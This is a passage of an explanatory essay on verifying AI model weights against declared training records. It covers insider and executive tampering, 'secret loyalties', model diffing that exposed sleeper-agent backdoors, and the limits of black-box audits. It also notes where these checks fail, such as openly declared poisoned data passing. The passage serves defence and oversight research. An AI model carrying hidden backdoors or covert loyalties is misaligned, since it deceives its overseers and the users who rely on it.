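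A passed check means that the declared recipe produced the weights, but not that the recipe was harmless, since a developer who openly declares a poisoned batch will pass. Someone still has to read the data, which has all the difficulties of screening. In the insider case, the suspect weights would fail because the insider never declared the extra training. Repeating the declared steps from the last trusted checkpoint would give the sanctioned weights instead. If the company has saved enough checkpoints, the first one that doesn't match also shows roughly when the undeclared training took place, and the access logs for that period narrow down who could have run it.

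The records help least when the person who approves training is the one to worry about. *AI-enabled coups*, a post accompanying the report by Davidson and colleagues, raises the possibility of a chief executive using the company's own AI to instil secret loyalties that nobody else can detect. Every training step might then have a valid signature. The report recommends that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several parties. If auditors outside the company hold their own copies, an executive can't decide alone what counts as the reference.

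### What developers say they do

The idea of reviewing a model by its changes comes from software development. *Model Diffing*, a wiki page on the term, quotes Anthropic's interpretability team, which hoped that developers could review the safety of a new model by focusing on how it had changed from one already deployed. Anthropic has since credited model diffing with revealing hidden backdoors. Those backdoors were in the sleeper agents, which its own researchers had built and whose training text they had.

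Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* is the closest published account of a method a company could run routinely. This informal research update describes simple agents that write their own prompts, look for differences between two models' behaviour and then check them. A fixed set of prompts can miss rare differences, and the interpretability team reports that the agents reliably find interesting differences. But an agent that only questions the models still has to find the trigger by chance, and black-box audits of the secretly loyal models failed at this step.

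All of this work is research, and a brief search turned up no system card or risk report from 2026 in which a developer describes comparing a checkpoint with its sanctioned version to look for tampering. Developers may well do so privately, since publishing the checks would also help an insider evade them.
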